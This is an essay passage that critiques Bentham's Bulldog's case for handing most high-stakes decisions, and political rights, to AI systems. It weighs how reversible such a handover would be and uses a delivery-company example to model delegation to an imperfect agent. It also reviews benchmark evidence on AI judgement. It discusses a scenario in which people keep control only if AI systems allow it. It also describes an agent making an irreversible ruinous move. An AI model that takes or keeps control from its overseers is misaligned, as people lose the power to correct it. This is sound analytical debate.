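Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an early handover should be reversible, and proposes a legal process for people to take back control, similar to a constitutional convention. Bentham's Bulldog also wants AI systems to worry about locking in their own values, and thinks current models already worry about this more than most people do.

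A legal process for taking back control would give people formal authority, but their real authority would depend on who runs the courts, the economy and the sources of information they use to decide. "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that people would have little influence over any of these by the time they wanted control back.

The proposed method of handing over control would make the handover harder to reverse. Bentham's Bulldog thinks one of the more promising ways is to give digital minds political rights, after which they would eventually outnumber human voters and make nearly all decisions. To reverse that, people would have to outvote a much larger group or take away its rights. Bentham's Bulldog regards disenfranchising digital minds as a grave wrong, and so would probably condemn the means needed to reverse the handover.

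Supporters of handing over can fairly reply that leaving power with people can be irreversible too, and that waiting can do harm, because people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. But people who wait can still hand over later, when they know more about AI systems, unless they have locked in institutions that prevent it or run out of time. Once they hand over, they can return to human control only if the AI systems let them. So waiting seems better unless the harm done in the meantime is very large or a decision can't wait. A middle option is a machine like Russell's, which is unsure what people want and could question the owners' aims without replacing them.

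### When an imperfect planner is worth using

Most decisions to delegate have much lower stakes than the future of civilisation. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when it is rational to let an AI system decide even though its values differ from one's own. People already delegate in this way to financial advisers, who want to charge fees their clients would rather not pay. Whether it is rational depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how well its values match, and its reach, meaning the options and problems it has access to.

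Universal delegation, where someone is willing to let the agent make any decision at all, is very demanding. Even if the agent has the same values, the person must totally trust its beliefs. In symbols, if *X* is the payoff of any option and *t* is any number,

E[*X* | the agent expects at least *t*] ≥ *t*.

If the delivery company's owners learned that the agent expected a plan to earn at least £50,000, they would have to expect at least that much themselves, and likewise for every other plan and figure. The condition is stricter if the agent's values may differ from theirs. If the owners learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent would have to share every preference they then had between plans. Herrmann and colleagues prove this for a wide range of decisions, assuming both sides maximise expected utility.

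Owners can sometimes let an agent decide whether to take a bet even if its forecasts are too cautious. Suppose the owners think there is a 50% chance of snow tomorrow. The agent will forecast either 60% or 40%, but the owners know these forecasts are too cautious, because it always snows when the agent says 60% and never when it says 40%. Someone offers them a bet that pays £1 if it snows. If the bet costs 90p, the agent will refuse it even when it forecasts 60%, although the owners would want to accept if they knew that forecast. Even so, at any price, the owners do at least as well by letting the agent decide as by relying on their own 50% estimate.

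This is a problem for Bentham's Bulldog, whose proposal to hand over most high-stakes decisions is much closer to universal delegation. It is also a problem for anyone who thinks people must keep control of a decision until AI is perfectly aligned.

Delegating can also change which problems arise. An agent that can negotiate with 500 shops at once will find contracts that a manager would never have heard of, and will also have chances to sign bad ones. So the comparison is between

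the expected payoff when people decide, over the problems people would face,

and the expected payoff when the agent decides, over the problems the agent would face.

Herrmann and colleagues' scoring method can give the wrong result in this comparison because it counts refusing a bad gamble as a gain. This is a problem only when the two sides face different gambles, since an agent can then score better just by coming across worse gambles and refusing them. In one of their examples, a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice would leave it closed, but she can pay Bob $50 to decide for her after he has ruled out one of the wrong amounts. Hiring Bob scores higher, even though Alice would lose about $27 on average by hiring him and nothing by leaving the box closed. It is safer to compare expected payoffs directly.

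### A small chance of ruin

Suppose the delivery company makes one big plan a year. The manager's plans work half the time. A plan that works is worth £100,000 to the owners, and one that fails costs them £20,000, so the manager's plans are worth £40,000 a year on average. The agent's plans work 80% of the time. Because the agent leaves out some things the owners care about, its successful plans are worth only £80,000 to them. On average its plans are worth

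0.8 × £80,000 − 0.2 × £20,000 = £60,000.

The owners should use the agent, even though they like its successful plans less. If its wider reach also brings in new contracts worth £10,000 a year, the agent is worth £70,000, or £30,000 more than the manager.

But the agent's reach also lets it make a mistake that the manager couldn't, such as signing a contract that gives a rival control of every depot. This would cost the owners £5 million, and they could never undo it. If the chance of this is 1% a year, the expected loss is £50,000 a year, which is more than the agent's whole advantage.

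| What the owners take into account | Manager plans, average per year | Agent plans, average per year |
|---|---|---|
| How often plans work and what they are worth | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| The new contracts as well | £40,000 | £70,000 |
| A 1% yearly chance that the agent ruins the company | £40,000 | £20,000 |
| A 0.5% yearly chance that the manager does too | £15,000 | £20,000 |

The last row resembles a reply that Bentham's Bulldog makes about civilisation as a whole. People can cause disasters too, so the owners should count only the extra risk from using the agent. In this example, they should use it only if its yearly chance of ruining the company is less than 0.6 percentage points higher than the manager's (£30,000 divided by £5 million).

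Whether the owners can undo the mistake also matters a lot. If they could buy back the depots for £500,000, a 1% risk would cost them only £5,000 a year on average. The agent would then be worth £65,000, and they should use it even if the manager never made such a mistake.

The owners couldn't learn the size of the risk by watching the agent for a few years. An agent with a 1% chance of ruining the company each year has a 90% chance of not doing so in ten years, and it would probably earn more than the manager meanwhile. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 0.6%, the owners would need about 500 years of experience without a disaster. They could get this sooner by pooling records from 500 companies that use the same agent, but identical agents may all fail in the same unusual year.

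Herrmann and colleagues also consider learning by trial and error, where a person delegates, sees what happens and adjusts. They acknowledge that this works less well as the stakes rise. It suits choosing the order of delivery stops but not handing the government to AI, so a good record of running companies, one of the conditions Bentham's Bulldog sets, would be only modest evidence that a handover was safe.

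### Strong on problems with checkable answers

The probabilities in such a calculation depend on how good the agent's judgement is. AI systems have improved fastest where somebody can check the answer. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% correctly, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. The evaluator METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, and in its original figures the length that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks for a November update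 and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

METR also gave models tasks that require more judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a skill very close to the one Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems to have before a handover.

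Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar gap in ordinary office work. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Two of the six are at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

### Choosing between research proposals

Choosing which research to do is a good example of high-level planning, because a poor choice can waste months of competent work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good AI safety proposals from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least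 two points apart, with strong confidence about both.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's favourite from a pair 60% of the time. Other researchers would have done so an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both very strong at other tasks, were close to chance.

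No model released after Fable 5 scored clearly above chance. If judgement improved automatically as models got better at mathematics and coding, at least some of the newer ones should have done so.

Some of the failure looks fixable. Models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question behind it, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. Guessing would get about half right, so the model was probably applying the wrong standard consistently, which is easier to correct than an inability to judge. Its score also rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to think.

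Baig and colleagues reached the human figure of 77% by keeping only the clearest cases. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 wrote very little and apparently couldn't search the web. The test also measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would have succeeded. If the researchers' choices were right 80% of the time, a model that was always right would score only 80%. Bentham's Bulldog could therefore say that a test like this would undervalue an AI system with better judgement than people, though a score close to chance is hardly a sign of such judgement.

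### Better plans for weaker questions

*TASTE* is about choosing which project is worth doing. Models do much better when somebody has already chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI research. Both groups chose experiments, saw the results and decided what to try next, while a separate AI system wrote the code for the models. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert on each problem with less than half the computing power, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The margin is uncertain. Models' performance has been doubling every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing power saved, but it doubles only about every 15 months when measured by final scores.

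Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead on *TasteVal*, but warns that leaked information may have inflated its score. He describes Astra as highly intelligent but unwise, and finds that it solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, although he reports that most of the feedback he has seen is also negative.

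A test in political science found the same split within single proposals. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), 19 models each proposed 15 studies of American politics. PhD candidates and AI graders compared the proposals with summaries of published papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, without knowing which was which. They judged how convincingly each design would answer its question and how much the answer would teach them. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models from 2026 produced better designs than his. Most of them still asked less valuable questions than he did.

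Hall and Myers aren't sure this means the models have poor judgement, because the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. They suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person came up with it. If so, making the models more intelligent wouldn't fix the problem. The same could be true of the owners' attachment to the villages, which matters to the company's plans because the owners are the ones who feel it.

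The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports. A plausible reason for the gap is that developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score each attempt. Nobody can score company strategies the way a proof checker can score a million attempted proofs in a day. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect how fast AI transforms society to depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on AI's abilities.

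The gap is clearest in choosing aims, since almost every model scored close to chance on *TASTE*. It is narrower in some other open-ended work, such as designing experiments and studies, because models have improved quickly there. A delivery agent might already be better than the manager at designing a trial of longer delivery windows, but it would be less reliable at judging whether the company should care more about punctuality or about the villages.

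This doesn't mean people are good at such choices. If experts agree only slightly more often than chance about which of two projects is better, replacing one expert with an AI system may not make the decision much worse, and it would be quicker and cheaper. But this only supports using AI systems to save effort on choices where either option would do. Bentham's Bulldog's argument depends on AI systems being clearly better than people at the choices that matter most, and there is no agreed way yet to tell whether they are.
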